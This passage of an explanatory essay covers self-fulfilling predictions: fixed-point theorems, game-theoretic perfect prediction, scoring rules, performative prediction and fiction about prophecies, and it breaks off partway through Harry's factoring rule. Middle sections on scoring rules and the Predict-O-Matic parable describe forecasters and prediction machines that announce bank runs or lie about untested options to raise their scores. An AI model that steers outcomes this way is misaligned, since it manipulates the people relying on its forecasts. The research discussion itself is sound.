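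Perdomo shows that a forecaster can also learn from experience without knowing f. In each round, the forecaster publishes a prediction, observes the outcome, and updates its forecasting rule with an algorithm designed to keep its accumulated errors small even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After n rounds it has n rules, and it picks one at random for each new case. Its average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The result requires bounded outcomes but not a continuous response.

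Perdomo's forecasts are right only on average, so they are consistent with the poll with a jump, for which no forecast is correct. Suppose a pollster facing many such elections announces 49.9% in half of them and 50% in the other half. The results are 60% and 40% respectively, so the forecasts average 49.95% and the results average 50%. The forecasts will pass any test that treats 49.9% and 50% as nearly the same, although each one misses by about 10 points. Randomising can therefore give a forecaster a good long-run record, but it does not produce a forecast that comes true on a particular occasion.

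Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match outcomes in this statistical sense and still explain none of the variation in them. For example, a forecast that an event has a 50% chance may be correct because publishing it made the chance 50%, even though a different forecast would have made the event almost certain.

### Do people respond continuously?

In 1982 Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. The number of voters is always a whole number, so vote shares change in steps, and a function defined only on those steps need not have a fixed point. He also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. Finally, he thought the proof was redundant, because pollsters had already published election forecasts that turned out to be right.

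Simon replied, and Aubert answered him in 1983. According to Aubert's hostile account, Simon held that a valid mathematical deduction from empirical premises must lead to empirically valid conclusions. Aubert rejected this in general, and thought it especially weak here because the premise that voters' reactions are continuous was "empirically meaningless". The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the point about whole numbers in a 1998 letter to a newspaper, insisting that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

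With many voters, an announced election forecast can be very nearly correct, although Aubert and Barrow are right that the theorem does not strictly apply to an election. Suppose the pollster announces that exactly k people will vote for the candidate. If k is 0, the result is at least as high as the forecast, and if k is the whole electorate, it is at most as high. So there are two neighbouring forecasts, k and k + 1, such that k is not too high and k + 1 is not too low. Suppose also that raising the forecast by one vote never lowers the result by more than 19 votes. Then the errors of the two forecasts add up to at most 20 votes, so at least one forecast is within 10 votes of the result it produces, a negligible error in an electorate of ten million.

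The same argument does not help when the only voter is a contrarian who votes against the forecast, because either forecast is then wrong by one vote, which is the whole electorate.

This also helps answer the objection that continuity is empirically meaningless. No set of election results could show that a response is mathematically continuous, but the approximate version of the argument needs only a limit on how steeply the result reacts to the forecast, and a pollster could gather evidence about that. The serious danger is a threshold that many people react to at once, such as a headline about who is in the lead, because having many voters does not smooth out the resulting jump.

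Aubert's other objections concern the theorem's purpose. Past successes show that a published forecast can be right, but they don't show whether the pollsters succeeded because voters ignored them. Simon's argument covers voters who react strongly, but it cannot establish that actual voters meet its conditions. Another critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, argues that the proof depends mainly on assumptions about society that Brouwer's theorem does not supply. It also objects to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a minor irregularity that forecasters need to correct.

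Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist in such an economy, even if it is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. The result for a single price therefore does not automatically extend to forecasts that give traders information about many things at once.

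### A belief that changes its own accuracy

People can make a forecast come true or fail without doing anything about it, if something else responds to what they believe. Chris Leong gives an example in *The Unexpected Clanging*, an online puzzle. A woman sits in front of two boxes, one of which contains a toy monkey that will clang its cymbal in an hour. Three seconds before the clang, she forms her final estimate p of the probability that the monkey is in the first box. Omega, a predictor that can simulate her thinking perfectly, worked out p before she entered the room and used it to decide where to put the monkey. The probability q that Omega put it in the first box is

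- q = p/2 if she settles on an estimate above 0
- q = 1 if she settles on 0 or forms no estimate

If she settles on 40%, the true chance is 20%, and if she settles on 20%, it is 10%. The only solution of p = p/2 is p = 0, and Omega has made an exception for that case. So she can immediately work out that any estimate she settles on is wrong. She has no decision to make, and nothing she does with the estimate affects the monkey's position. Leong designed the puzzle to show that expectations alone can cause this problem, and concludes that the person making the estimate cannot win.

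Several readers looked for ways out. One asked why her estimate has to be exactly right. If she estimates one in a million, the true chance is one in two million, and she can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a smaller estimate. Her position is therefore hopeless only if the estimate must be exact. The pollster facing a jump at 50% can't shrink the error this way, because every forecast misses by at least 10 points.

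Another reader noted that every computable function of a real number is continuous, so any rule that Omega could compute from p should have a fixed point. Omega's rule here requires checking whether p is exactly 0. If p is given as an unending decimal, Omega might read a million zeros and still not know whether a 1 comes next. But people do not form estimates with infinitely many digits. If the person can choose only fractions or short decimals, Omega can easily tell whether she has chosen 0, and there is again no fixed point.

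Other readers suggested that she base her estimate on a quantum random number generator, which no simulation could predict. This would defeat Omega, but it abandons the assumption that Omega knows her final estimate in advance.

### Games in which everyone knows the outcome

A prediction about a game must still come true after several players react to it, each of whom may want to change a different part of the predicted outcome. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) start from this requirement and ask which outcome players could reach if they all knew from the beginning that they would reach it.

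In one example, a game of trust, Peter moves first and can either stop or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or betray him.

| Outcome | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, which starts from the last move. If Mary gets to move, she receives 2 by betraying or 1 by cooperating, so she betrays. Peter foresees this, so he stops and gets 0 rather than continuing and getting −1. Mary also gets 0, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation.

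Fourny and colleagues reason from the first move instead. Suppose everyone knew that the game would end in betrayal. Peter would then stop, because 0 is better than −1. His stopping would make the prediction false, so betrayal cannot be the predicted outcome. Cooperation is then the only outcome left if Peter trusts Mary, so trusting her gives him 1, while stopping gives him 0. He therefore trusts her, she cooperates, and both get 1.

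The method applies two rules at each node that the game reaches:

1. Discard an outcome if the player who is moving has another branch on which every remaining outcome is better for that player.
2. If every remaining outcome on one branch is better for the player than every remaining outcome elsewhere, the player takes that branch.

According to Fourny and colleagues, stopping can rule out betrayal even though Peter never stops, because the argument is a proof by contradiction. It shows that Peter would stop if the players predicted betrayal, which can be true even though nobody predicts betrayal and Peter does not stop.

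The outcome that remains is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Fourny and colleagues prove that it exists, is unique, and is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for every player. The proof covers finite games without chance in which players move in turn, know all earlier moves, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. It also assumes that all the players reason in this way and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

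The two methods can give very different results in longer games. Suppose a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time, up to five, and Peter and Mary alternate between turns, each choosing to take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. The loser gets a smaller payoff, which also grows with each turn. Under backward induction, Peter takes the first dollar. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, a prediction that Mary will take the pot at her first turn would make Peter take it before her, so that outcome is ruled out. The same reasoning rules out Mary taking the pot at her second turn, so the game continues until Peter takes all five dollars.

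Backward induction explains Peter's first move by what Mary would do at her turn, but if everyone reasons by backward induction, her turn never comes. If it did come, she would have evidence that Peter does not reason as the theory assumes. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium avoids this problem because it makes no assumptions about what players would do at points the game never reaches.

The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who distinguishes two ways of thinking about time. In "occurring time", a person treats the past as fixed and the future as branching, so Mary takes Peter's trust as given and asks which branch is better for her. In "projected time", she assumes that others have correctly predicted her act, and that if she acted differently, they would have predicted that instead. Her act does not cause Peter's earlier move, but she does not hold that move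 fixed when she imagines acting differently. Fourny and colleagues compare this attitude to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Dupuy turns it into an ethical maxim that one should never do something one could not have done if others had foreseen it. Betraying Peter breaks this maxim, because he would have stopped if he had foreseen it.

In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) applies the idea to games in which players choose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee at least 1 by defecting, so neither would go along with a prediction that gives them 0, which eliminates the two unequal outcomes. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, which eliminates the outcome where both defect. Both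 players therefore cooperate. In simultaneous games, however, the procedure may eliminate every outcome. Fourny proves only that when an equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto-optimal.

### Could Mary still betray Peter?

The obvious objection is that Mary can still betray Peter once he has trusted her. She can see that he has already moved, and betrayal gives her 2 instead of 1. Fourny and colleagues describe betrayal as "logically impossible" at this point, but they also explain that Mary "forbids to herself" to choose it because she has reasoned that it is illogical, and a person can ignore such a prohibition.

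Fourny's answer depends on what it means to choose freely. Standard game theory assumes that a player's choice is independent of other players' choices and predictions. Fourny requires only that the player could have acted otherwise, which is compatible with others having predicted the choice. On this view, Mary could have betrayed Peter, but he would then have foreseen it and stopped. When she chooses, however, she already knows that he did not stop. Fourny's answer explains why Mary would never get the chance to betray Peter if she were going to, but it gives her no reason to prefer 1 to 2 once she has the chance.

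The disagreement is about how Mary responds, not about whether predictions must be self-consistent. The table shows the result of each expected outcome under two assumptions about her.

| Outcome that everyone expects | Result if Mary takes the larger payoff | Result if Mary rules out betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | Peter stops | Cooperation |
| Cooperation | Betrayal | Cooperation |
| Betrayal | Peter stops | Peter stops |

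Each column has exactly one fixed point. If Mary takes the larger payoff when her turn comes, the only prediction that comes true is that Peter stops, as backward induction implies. If she rules out betrayal and Peter knows it, the only such prediction is that they cooperate. So the uniqueness theorem shows that cooperation is the only self-consistent prediction for people who already think about their choices in projected time, but not for all rational players.

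Fourny accepts a version of this limit, holding that the players need only believe that they predict one another correctly. Someone who sincerely believes that others can predict her is less likely to betray them, and the theory may describe such people well. But Peter has to know that Mary is one of them before he trusts her, because he gets −1 if he is wrong.

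## If several predictions would come true, which one gets made?

Some response functions have more than one fixed point. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a local bank this week. If it publishes a chance below 30%, few people worry, and the real chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 30% or more, people hurry to withdraw their money before others do, and the real chance is 98%. So 10% and 98% are both self-consistent predictions.

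A forecaster who only wants to state the true chance of a run has no reason to prefer 10% to 98%, because either will be right once the newspaper prints it. But the bank will probably survive the week if the newspaper prints 10%, and almost certainly face a run if it prints 98%. The number it prints depends on other things, such as how it pays its forecaster or what it printed last week.

### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

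A scoring rule grades a forecaster by the probability she gave to what then happened. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score only by reporting the probability she believes, provided her report does not affect the outcome. One such rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 if she was certain and right, and the lower the probability she gave to the outcome, the more negative it is.

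The two self-consistent forecasts have these expected log scores:

- Announcing 10%: 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.325
- Announcing 98%: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098

No other announcement does better, because the real chance of a run is constant within each range, so the best report in each range is the true one. A forecaster who maximises her score will therefore announce 98% and almost certainly cause a run. She would do this even with no wish to harm the bank, because she can expect a higher score when the chance of a run is 98% than when it is 10%. If alarmed depositors caused a run only 85% of the time, announcing 85% would score about −0.423, and she would announce 10% instead.

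Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this preference for extremes is general. In their bank-run example, the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, at least one of the 10% and 90% forecasts scores better than the 60% forecast.

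A score-maximising forecaster may also announce something that is not a fixed point at all. Suppose the chance of a run is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when she announces p, so that 60% is the only self-consistent forecast. The newspaper fines her the square of her error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't. Her expected fine is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.3 − 0.1p

Her expected fine is smallest when p = 1. She therefore announces that a run is certain, which makes the real chance 80% and her expected fine 0.2. With the honest forecast of 60%, her expected fine would have been 0.24. Under the log score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for false certainty, she would announce about 82%, and the real chance would be about 71%.

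If q is the real chance, her expected fine is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how wrong she is, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A small exaggeration adds very little to the first term, because the error is squared. But it also changes q, which changes the second term roughly in proportion to the exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. If the response function varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome zero probability.

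They also looked for better scoring rules. When there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some rules make the best report arbitrarily close to self-consistent. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. For example, a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

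Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest paying the forecaster according to an unbiased estimate of how far her forecast was from the real chance, which in effect removes the q(1 − q) part. For example, if the newspaper could observe two independent outcomes with the same chance q, coded as 1 or 0, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would average (p − q)². The forecaster then gains nothing by making the world more predictable. In the original bank example, she goes from preferring the run to being indifferent between the run and calm.

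### Retraining until nothing changes

The same problem arises for statistical models that learn from data they have influenced. A lender's model may rate an applicant as risky, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a general framework for such cases. A model with parameters θ gives rise to data with a distribution D(θ), and its loss measures how badly its predictions fit the data. They distinguish two goals:

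- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model itself would produce.

"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins. Each coin has a mark X of 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The real probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts 75% for coins marked 1, which matches the real probability. The optimal model forecasts 83% when the real probability is 77%, but it has a lower loss because its forecasts make the coins more predictable.

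Lenders and other users of such models often retrain them, which means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced, releasing it, and repeating. A stable model is a fixed point of this process. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

ρ = εβ/γ

Here ε is how far the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. When the model is one number and the loss is squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response function, so this is the same condition under which repeated correction worked for the polls.

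The condition also rules out the bank run. If 10% and 98% are both fixed points, the response rises 88 points between them, so its average slope there is 1 and ρ cannot be below 1. The convergence theorem therefore covers only cases with a single stable model. Even that model may be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples with ρ between ½ and 1 in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all the models when each is scored on the data that its own use produces.

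Later work studied problems that don't meet this condition. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from several earlier models instead of only the latest. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can always find one.

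Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models released by a "no-regret" algorithm. Such an algorithm's average loss ends up almost as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The random choice is approximately stable however people respond to predictions. Their *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) then greatly reduces the number of models the forecaster has to release, which matters to a company that can update its model only a few dozen times a year. It also shows that if ρ is at most 1, the average of the models its method finds is itself stable.

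These results make stability much easier to reach, but they don't help to choose between calm and a run. Random mixtures even add candidates, because every mixture of stable forecasts is also stable. Suppose the newspaper prints 10% in half of all weeks and 98% in the other half. Each forecast is already the best one for the outcomes it produces, so no single forecast could do better than the mixture over all the weeks.

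### Predicting the result of each decision

When a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the forecaster can say what would happen under each decision. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing prevents them. Any single forecast is wrong, but "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do. This method works in general only if the forecast affects the outcome in no other way and no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

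A forecaster can still lie about one option to steer the decision towards another. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A decision maker wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under option A and a 25% chance under option B. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and her expected log score is about −0.693. If she says that A has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses B, so nobody tests her false claim about A, and her honest forecast of 25% for B raises her expected score to about −0.562. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best.

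Hudson proves that two or more competing forecasters can overcome the problem. Each forecaster's reward is her own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. If one of them steers the decision towards a more predictable option, the others' scores rise as much as hers, so she gains nothing. The decision maker chooses the option that received the most favourable forecast from any forecaster. In every equilibrium, this is the option that is actually best, and the forecasters predict its outcome honestly. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, though small errors in those forecasts may not lower their rewards.

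The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, that they all play an equilibrium, and that the decision maker sticks to the rule. Hudson also describes a rule that makes honesty about every option strictly best. Under this rule, the decision maker always chooses an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. But a small error by one forecaster would then make the decision maker choose an option for no good reason, so this version depends much more on the forecasters knowing the true probabilities.

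The newspaper could use Hudson's method by treating the number it prints as the decision. Two forecasters would privately tell the editor that printing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run and that printing 98% leads to a 98% chance. The editor, who wants the bank to survive, would print 10%. The forecasters would supply the response function, and the editor would choose the fixed point.

### Does a predictor have to model itself?

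The forecaster who announced a run to raise her score knew how readers would react. A predictor that knows nothing about its own influence might seem safer. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that answers questions about the future. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* explains that the worries in the story include self-fulfilling answers and a tendency to make the world easier to predict.

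Suppose the machine's model of the world includes a forecasting machine whose answers people read, but the machine does not recognize that its current calculation is producing one of those answers. It then cannot choose an answer for the effects that answer would have. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes several ways it could still make a self-fulfilling forecast.

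The simplest is repeated use. Suppose the machine makes a new forecast each week, using what the newspaper printed last week and how depositors are reacting. If the first forecast was 20%, the real chance is 10%, so the machine forecasts 10% the next week and every week after that. If the first forecast was 35%, the machine moves to 98% and stays there.

The machine may also go through these steps in a single calculation. Suppose it has learned that a certain predictor is always right, and it makes its forecast by revising a story about the future until the story is consistent. If the predictor in the story forecasts 35%, depositors panic and the chance becomes 98%, so the machine changes the predictor's forecast to 98%, and the story is consistent. This can happen whether the predictor is the machine itself or a different one. Something similar could happen if the machine simulates a predictor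 that simulates another predictor, and so on. Each predictor would forecast the reaction to the forecast of the one inside it, which brings the result one step closer to a fixed point.

The author later doubted that revising a story would always work this way, because changing the forecast to fit the events may make the events a less plausible reaction to it. A consistent story would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find it. Corrections can also go back and forth forever, as they did in the poll with a steep response.

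When repeated corrections do settle on a forecast, the starting point can determine which one. In Oesterheld and colleagues' smooth bank run, repeated correction leads from 59% down to 10%, and from 61% up to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would come true, but any small error moves later forecasts away from it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes the same point about training methods that adjust a forecast while treating the outcome as given. The fixed point they reach depends on the starting point and the search procedure.

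None of these processes compares the two fixed points, so none favours the run because it scores better. Hudson lists competition between predictors as one way the comparison can happen outside the predictor. Suppose a thousand towns each have their own bank and forecasting machine, and the towns keep replacing the machines that have the worst scores with copies of those that have the best. Machines that announce runs score about −0.098 on average and the others about −0.325, so after a while most towns have a machine that announces runs, even if the machines have no information about whether anyone reads their forecasts.

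One suggested remedy is to ask the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its answer and the answers of any other powerful predictors. This gives the editor a hidden prediction, which avoids the loop. Printing it may make it false, so she would still need to know how readers would react.

### Choosing among one's own self-fulfilling beliefs

A person's beliefs can also help make themselves true. The philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a man about to leap across a chasm. Confidence helps him, so that if he is 40% sure of reaching the other side, his chance is 40%, and if he is 90% sure, it is 90%. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point, and he has to settle on one.

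Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Demski and several colleagues have developed, gives him two rules:

1. He may hold only a belief that will be accurate once he holds it.
2. Among those beliefs, he should hold the one with the best expected consequences.

The man should therefore be certain that he will succeed. *On decision-prediction fixed points* recommends the same policy for self-confidence in general. Someone who thinks she can improve will work at it and get better, but if she thinks she can't, she won't try. Either belief would turn out to be true, so she might as well choose the more useful one.

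The man need not be irrational in choosing a belief for its benefits. He has no evidence that favours one fixed point over another until he settles on one, and then his belief is accurate. Ordinary decisions are similar. Someone who decides to order soup comes to expect that she will order it, and nobody thinks she should first have looked for evidence about what she was going to order.

He also can't choose a belief just by aiming to be as accurate as possible. Oesterheld and colleagues compare their results with theories of rational belief that Greaves discusses. Under an evidential theory, he should hold the belief with the best expected accuracy, taking into account how the belief affects the facts. In the leap, certainty of success and certainty of failure would be equally good, since both would be perfectly accurate. Under a causal theory in which he keeps revising his belief until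 it is stable, any degree of confidence would be acceptable. He has to choose by something besides accuracy, and whether he survives is an obvious candidate.

FixDT is stricter than advice to think positively. Suppose the man's chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5p when his confidence is p. FixDT allows him only 60% confidence, although being certain would raise his chance to 80%. He might reasonably prefer to be overconfident, since that would make him more likely to survive.

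Demski considers a similar case, in which a news network cuts its honest forecasts of bank runs by 10% to calm people. He objects that such figures are no longer really probabilities, and that viewers who notice the bias will add the 10% back. The second objection is a good one against the network, but it doesn't apply to the man at the chasm, because nothing will correct for his overconfidence when he jumps. In his case, accuracy and survival conflict, and FixDT puts accuracy first without showing that he should do the same.

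An agent may also have trouble learning which beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose a robot's motor runs if the robot thinks it probably will, and stays off otherwise. If the robot believes the motor will stay off regardless of what the robot expects, it will expect the motor to stay off and be right every time. The correct theory also predicts that the motor stays off when the robot expects it to, so nothing the robot observes will reveal its mistake. An ordinary agent could test the belief by trying to switch the motor on, but this robot would have to expect the motor to run while believing that it won't, which the first rule forbids.

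One reply is that every agent remains ignorant about some options it never tries. But an agent's inability to discover what it controls is a bigger problem for FixDT, which was meant to explain how an agent controls anything at all through its expectations. Demski thinks agents may be able to learn about fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, because a slightly wrong belief then moves towards the fixed point. Fixed points that repel nearby beliefs, like 60% in the smooth bank run, are much harder to learn about, and the best fixed point may be one of them.

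People may also be unable to choose the belief they want. A commenter on *On decision-prediction fixed points* points out that someone can know what she will do and still wish she would do something else. If she knows from long experience that she will stay in bed tomorrow, she may be unable to believe "I will get up early," even though that prediction would also come true if she believed it.

A worried depositor has even less choice, because her own belief has almost no effect on whether there is a run. Once the newspaper has printed 98% and her neighbours are queuing, the only accurate belief she can hold is that the bank is in trouble. If all the depositors could change their minds together, staying calm would be self-consistent too, but FixDT lets each of them choose only among beliefs that she can make true herself.

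## What do stories about prophecies and time loops show?

In many stories, someone hears a prophecy, tries to prevent what it foretells, and brings it about. These stories don't show that nobody can escape a true prediction, because an author chooses the prophecy and the ending together and needs only one pair that fits. Whether the character could have escaped depends on her whole response function, including what she would have done if she had heard a different prophecy, which most stories leave out.

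### Prophecies that come true because people try to avoid them

In Sophocles' play, an oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He thinks the king and queen of Corinth are his parents, so he leaves Corinth. On the road he quarrels with a stranger and kills him. The stranger is Laius, his real father, who had abandoned him as a baby because of a similar prophecy. As Rennick (2021) notes in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Oedipus thinks the prophecy will come true unless he acts to prevent it, so he does not consider it infallible.

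Oedipus wants to defy the oracle, but he has the response function of a conformer. If he hears "you will kill your father", he leaves home and kills Laius. If he had heard "you will not kill your father", he would presumably have stayed in Corinth, and Laius would have lived. So both prophecies are self-consistent. A response function records what an agent would do, which may not be what the agent is trying to do. Oedipus gets the opposite of what he wants because he doesn't know who his father is. If the oracle had added that the stranger on the road would be Laius, his father, he could have let the man pass.

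In "Appointment in Samarra", which Somerset Maugham told in a 1933 play, a man in Baghdad meets Death, mistakes Death's gesture for a threat, and flees to Samarra. Death had gestured in surprise at seeing him in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra. Nobody tells the man the prediction that he will die in Samarra, so he reacts only to the gesture. Rennick mentions a parody by Terry Pratchett in which Death does tell the wizard Rincewind that they have an appointment elsewhere and asks if he would mind going there, but Rincewind declines.

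Rennick's own example also depends on a mistake. A seer writes in her diary that Sue will end up trapped in the cellar. Sue is afraid of the dark and never goes down there, but she misreads "Sue" as "Prue", her twin sister's name. She rushes down to rescue Prue, forgets the keys and traps herself. Fiction is full of vague or misleading prophecies, perhaps partly because they let an author write about a character who is determined to defy the prophecy and still have it come true.

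### Readers who have no wish to defy

A prophecy can also come true because the person who hears it is happy to go along with it. In a 1968 paper that Rennick quotes, the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines finding an old library book about his own life. At 3:03 he turns to the entry for 3:03, which reads "He is reading me". In the entry for 3:28, he leaves the library to see the president of the university. Reading this reminds him of his 3:30 appointment. He turns back to the entry for 3:22, which mentions this reminder.

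Goldman wants to keep his appointment, so he leaves at 3:28. If the entry for 3:28 had him still reading, he might have forgotten the appointment and kept reading, so that entry could have been accurate too. Like the man who learns that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, Goldman fulfils the prediction without being compelled to. The example does not cover a counterpredictive reader, for whom nobody could write an accurate entry.

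Rennick points out that a book like Goldman's doesn't have to involve a causal loop. If its author saw the future, then Goldman's leaving helped to cause the entry, which helped to cause his leaving. But if a supercomputer calculated the entry from the laws of nature and the state of the world, all the causes run forward in time.

*Devs*, a 2020 television series by Alex Garland, is about a company with a computer that can display any past or future event. In the seventh episode, employees watch themselves a moment in the future and repeat the words they hear themselves say. In The Ringer's *Making Sense of the Science and Philosophy of ‘Devs’*, several philosophers considered whether this is possible. Ben Lennertz said that the initial state of the universe determines both that the employees will watch the screen and how they will react. Erin Flynn added that they say the words partly because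 they have heard them, and that the computer would have made different predictions if nobody had been watching.

These answers explain how the scene could be consistent, but not why everyone in the room repeats what they hear. People who repeat whatever they hear will make any words on the screen come true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discussing the series in *The quantum computer that knows all*, found the characters' conformity "wildly implausible" as human behaviour.

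Forest, who runs the company, asks his colleague Katie what would happen if the screen showed her folding her arms and she put her hands in her pockets instead. She replies that she couldn't, because the future is as fixed as the past. But the computer can be accurate without anything preventing this act of defiance. If she would put her hands in her pockets whichever of the two images she saw, her response function has one fixed point, and an accurate computer would display it. She would never see herself fold her arms. An accurate image is impossible only if she would also fold her arms when the screen showed her hands in her pockets.

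In the last episode, the engineer Lily sees a prediction of herself shooting Forest, but throws the gun away instead. The series presents this as extraordinary, although many people would do the same if they saw themselves commit a murder. A reader of Aaronson's post suggested a simpler test, and Aaronson agreed that real engineers would try it. The test is to program a light to be on one second from now if and only if the computer predicts that it will be off then.

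### What stops a relay from fooling Chiang's Predictor?

Ted Chiang's *What’s expected of us* (2005), a one-page story in *Nature*, describes a toy called a Predictor. It has a button and a green light that flashes one second before anyone presses the button. Nobody can fool it. If people try to press the button before the light flashes, the flash still comes first, however fast they move. If they wait for a flash, intending not to press the button afterwards, the flash never comes.

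A player's policy is one of the four response functions for a yes/no prediction:

| Policy | After a flash | After no flash | What the light can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | press | press | flash |
| Never press | don't press | don't press | stay dark |
| Play along | press | don't press | either |
| Defy | don't press | press | neither |

The attempts that Chiang describes belong to the first two rows. People who are determined to press do so after a flash, and people who only wait for a chance to refrain never press at all. In both cases the light does the only thing consistent with their policy. To fool the Predictor, someone would have to press if the light stayed dark and refrain if it flashed. A person might be too slow or lose her nerve, but an engineer could attach a light sensor to a motor that presses the button at noon unless the sensor has detected a flash one second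 earlier. A flash would then prevent the press that causes it, and no flash would lead to a press that should have caused one.

The light box only makes a forecast false, which is ordinary. The circuit in Chiang's Predictor sends a signal back in time when someone presses the button, so the flash is an effect of the press, not a forecast of it. If both the Predictor and the relay work, no consistent history is possible.

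*On Lewis’s Way Out* (Smith, 2026) quotes the philosopher John Earman's 1972 description of a similar device, a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. The rocket fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch comes on if and only if a sensor detects the probe returning. The rocket therefore fires the probe if and only if it does not. Earman wanted to show that such paradoxes don't depend on human agency. Chiang's narrator takes the Predictor to prove that free will is an illusion, but the absence of free will can't explain why a relay would fail, because nobody attributes free will to a relay.

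The relay and the Predictor can't both work, but logic doesn't determine what fails. The motor may jam, the sensor may miss the flash, or the Predictor may turn out to be faulty. The relay may also work only partially, since a real sensor responds to brightness and a real motor can push weakly. If the brightness of the flash and the force of the push depend continuously on each other, there is a fixed point, as there was for the polls. For example, a dim flash could produce a weak push that sends back exactly that dim flash.

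In the story, a third of the people who play with a Predictor end up in hospital, because they conclude that their choices don't matter and stop making any. This does not follow from what the device does. The light flashes because someone presses the button, and it stays dark if they decide not to. *Ted Chiang's Time-Travel Narratives* (2022) argues that the story assumes a block universe, in which past, present and future all exist together. Nobody can change the future in such a universe, but a person's choice can still be the reason the future is as it is.

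### Harry Potter's factoring experiment

Some characters try to use the demand for consistency instead of fighting it. In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry has a Time-Turner that can take him back an hour. In Chapter 17, he asks a classmate to multiply two three-digit primes in secret and tell him the product, which is 181,429. Harry then finds a folded piece of paper that his future self has left for him. He plans to read it, write on a fresh sheet, and take that sheet back in time, where it will become the paper he found. He will follow this rule:

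1. If the paper is blank, write "101 × 101".
2. If it has two numbers whose product is 181,429, copy them.
3. If it has two numbers with any other product, add 2 to the number on the right. If that takes it above 997, add 2 to the number on the left instead and write 101 on the right.
4. If it has "997 × 997", leave the sheet blank.

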